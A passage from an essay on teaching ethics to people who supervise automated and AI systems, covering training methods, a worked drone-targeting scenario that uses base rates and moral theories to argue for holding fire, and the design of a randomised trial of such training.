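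Still, the study is useful to anyone designing a course for supervisors. The researchers think the leaders' part in the discussions mattered more than the film clips. If so, the training may have worked more by making clear what the people in charge expected than by improving anyone's moral reasoning. A hospital could copy that cheaply. The head of radiology could run the session herself and tell her staff to leave a report unsigned when they haven't had time to read the scan. She would then find it harder to object when somebody does.

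### Four ways to teach it

*Case discussion* is the simplest method. The trainer describes a situation, asks what people would do, and then changes a fact to see whether they change their minds. The Centre for Military Ethics publishes suitable questions, arranged like a pack of cards. One is whether it is acceptable for a commander to order medical staff to take off their Red Cross armbands because they spoil the camouflage. Discussion exposes people to considerations they hadn't thought of, but they know from the start that the case contains a moral problem, and they have plenty of time to solve it.

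*Structured decision steps* give people a fixed series of questions, such as who might be harmed and what they can still check. Under pressure, a short list can keep someone from forgetting bystanders. But people can also use it to justify a decision they have already made. A trainer can test for this by withholding one fact until late in the exercise and seeing whether anyone revisits an earlier answer.

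The third method puts moral problems inside technical exercises, so trainees have to notice them while doing something else. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an example from a Canadian course for United Nations military observers, who are unarmed. During a day-long field exercise, reservists played local militia abusing civilians. The researchers could watch trainees make decisions and compare their responses to the same script. According to the paper, the effect of such scenarios on ethical decisions remains under-researched, with the Iraq study a notable exception.

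Finally, supervisors can *practise objecting to a superior*. The instructor plays a manager who wants the system to keep running, and the trainee has to say what she has seen, what she is going to do and what she proposes instead. The manager should push back at least once, because many people can object politely but then give in. In some rounds the manager should be right because he has information the trainee lacks. Otherwise, she will learn only to be stubborn. Like failure exposure, this exercise lets people experience discomfort before it matters. The argument for it rests on that analogy, however, and the Iraq study doesn't test it, since its soldiers talked about reporting comrades without rehearsing it.

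### Should ethics be a separate course?

A separate ethics course gives trainees time to think. Someone still learning the controls has little attention to spare for whether a tempting target is lawful. Separate teaching also lets an outsider, such as a lawyer or a patient, raise questions that the technical instructor has stopped noticing. A course with its own place on the timetable is also harder to drop when the schedule gets tight.

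The case against teaching ethics in a separate course is that ethical problems at work are rarely identified as such, so supervisors who learn about ethics only in a seminar may not think of it when they need it. Many ethical decisions also depend on technical facts. For example, nobody can judge whether it is fair to rely on a diagnosis without knowing how often the software is wrong, and for which patients.

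Combining the two seems best, with a short separate session for the rules and vocabulary, then moral problems scattered through the ordinary simulator exercises. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* suggests something similar, using real dilemmas from missions as part of medical simulation sessions. Most of the hours should go to the simulator because noticing a problem takes practice. But the meta-analyses also offer some support for separate, focused workshops, and they did not compare the two approaches among supervisors of automation.

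### Ninety seconds with a drone

This scenario is invented, but its rule for opening fire comes from the Australian experiment. A supervisor is watching a road through an armed drone's camera. Her decision aid puts a red box marked "threat" around a man beside the road who is holding something long. Two people are standing in a doorway behind him. A friendly patrol will come within his range in 90 seconds. Her commander says the system has confirmed that the man is a threat and tells her to fire.

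The commander knows that a man is holding an object and that the aid has labelled him a threat. She is wrong to treat the label as confirmation that he is about to attack. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people filmed near this road are about to attack, and that the aid labels 90% of attackers and 5% of everyone else as threats. It will then label 18 attackers and 49 harmless people, so a man it labels has only a 27% chance of being an attacker.

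**Who may be harmed?** The man may die, and so may the people in the doorway. If he is an attacker, the soldiers in the patrol may die. The supervisor will also have to live with her decision.

The rules allow her to fire only if she has positively identified hostile intent. Civilians in the area carry weapons, so a rifle alone would not be enough. If she identifies an attacker, she still has to consider whether the likely harm to the people in the doorway would be out of proportion to the military gain.

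In the time left, she should first ask the patrol to stop and take cover, which takes a few seconds and may give her several more minutes. Then she can zoom in on the man's hands, look from another angle, and ask whether any friendly unit or known farmer is nearby. She should not spend the time rereading the aid's output, because seeing the same label again gives her no new evidence.

If she can't identify hostile intent, she should refuse and say so before the time runs out: "I can't confirm hostile intent. I'm holding fire. Keep the patrol back." She keeps watching, because her answer would change if he aimed a weapon at the patrol.

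As soon as it is safe, the supervisor should write down what the aid displayed and when, what she saw herself, what she checked, what the commander ordered and how she replied. She should do this before she learns who the man was, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they knew all along. Someone should later add whether the label was right. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* (Lee, Kenning and colleagues) recommends recording false positives and false negatives for a drone that helps medics prioritise casualties. The same records would help the next supervisor judge how far to trust a red box.

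### Where do moral theories agree about the drone?

The three best-known approaches to ethics all tell her to hold fire, for different reasons.

*Consequence-based* reasoning compares the likely results. If she fires, there is a 73% chance that she kills a harmless man, not counting the risk to the people in the doorway. If she holds fire while the patrol takes cover, and we assume an attacker would still kill a soldier one time in ten, the chance of losing a soldier is 0.27 × 0.1, or about 3%. Waiting is the better choice even if a soldier's life is valued at ten times a stranger's.

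*Duty-based* reasoning starts from what she owes to people, whatever the result. She must not deliberately attack a civilian, so she has to make sure he isn't one. A 27% chance is far too low for that, even if shooting him would calm the whole district.

*Virtue-based* reasoning asks what a person of good character would do in her place. An honest supervisor would admit that she doesn't know who the man is instead of using the red box as an excuse, and a brave one would also tell her commander that she doesn't know.

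The theories give different answers if the facts change. Suppose the patrol is stuck in a narrow lane and can't take cover, the doorway is empty, and better pictures raise the chance that the man is an attacker to 95%. He has still done nothing hostile. If an attacker would kill a soldier half the time, holding fire now carries a 48% chance of a soldier's death, while firing carries a 5% chance of killing a harmless man. A simple count of consequences favours firing.

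Someone who reasons from duty can object that the man has not shown the hostile intent the rule requires, and that a high probability does not make him forfeit his life. But the supervisor also has a duty to protect the patrol, so duty-based reasoning requires some way to rank the two duties. Virtue ethics gives the least definite answer, because loyalty and justice support different choices. It does draw attention to her motives, such as whether she wants to fire because she fears being blamed for a soldier's death.

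If supervisors under pressure tend to overestimate their certainty, a strict rule could save more lives over many missions than letting each supervisor weigh the consequences herself, so a consequentialist may also support the rule. In practice, supervisors have to follow the rules of engagement whichever ethical theory they prefer. The theories are more useful in the debrief, where trainees can ask whether the rule was a good one and what would have changed their minds.

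Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, argues that both remain relevant to autonomous weapons. He quotes a US Defense Department directive under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, and Bain thinks the traditional principles help to determine this. They do help with the reasons for a decision, but a supervisor with ninety seconds to decide also needs clear camera images and a patrol that can be reached by radio.

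### The missing trial

None of the studies described here gave ethics training to some supervisors of automation but not others and then compared their decisions. Warner and colleagues trained soldiers, who did not supervise machines. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues measured decisions made with an AI aid, but they tested the effect of the aid's labels, not of ethics training. Some of their cadets had completed an introduction to military ethics (31 of 54 in the first group and 9 of 27 in the second), but the published models don't include this as a factor. Even if they did, cadets who had taken the course might have differed from the rest in other ways. A suitable trial may exist elsewhere, perhaps unpublished within an army or a company.

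Such a trial would need to assign participants at random to three groups. The first would take a separate ethics course. The second would spend the same number of hours on simulator exercises that include moral problems, and the third would spend them on purely technical exercises with the same system. Comparing the first two groups would also help settle whether ethics should have its own course.

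Three months later, everyone would take what looks like a routine simulator check. They would have agreed beforehand that researchers might study their decisions, without knowing which ones. The test would contain new cases:

- six in which the agreed rules require the supervisor to refuse or stop;
- six in which they require her to go ahead, although something looks suspicious;
- two on which reasonable people disagree.

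A panel would agree on the right answers to the first twelve cases before the trial began. It should include lawyers, experienced supervisors and some of the people the system affects, and it should drop any case on which it can't agree. The aid would be right in some cases of each kind and wrong in others, so that nobody could do well by always accepting or always rejecting its advice. In a few cases, an actor playing a manager would press the supervisor to give the wrong answer.

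The researchers would mainly measure how often each group refused when it should have and how often it refused proper actions. After each case, the supervisor would say what she believed was happening, so that the researchers could separate factual mistakes from ethical ones. Two assessors who didn't know which group she was in would mark her reasoning in the two disputed cases.

A trial of moderate size could test whether training helps. If training raised the share of correct refusals from 60% to 75%, a trial with one case per person would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six cases per person, it would need about 62 in each group, assuming a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers. Detecting a difference between the two kinds of ethics training would take many more people, since that difference is probably smaller.

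The researchers should then follow the participants back to work, though their conduct there will be hard to interpret. In the Iraq study, the share of soldiers who said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating a civilian fell from 5.0% to 2.9%. That change could be due to chance, or there may have been less mistreatment to stop. Similarly, if trained supervisors of AI agents reported more faults to their managers, the agents might have become worse or the supervisors more honest. To find out which, the researchers would have to check a random sample of all the agents' finished work from every group.
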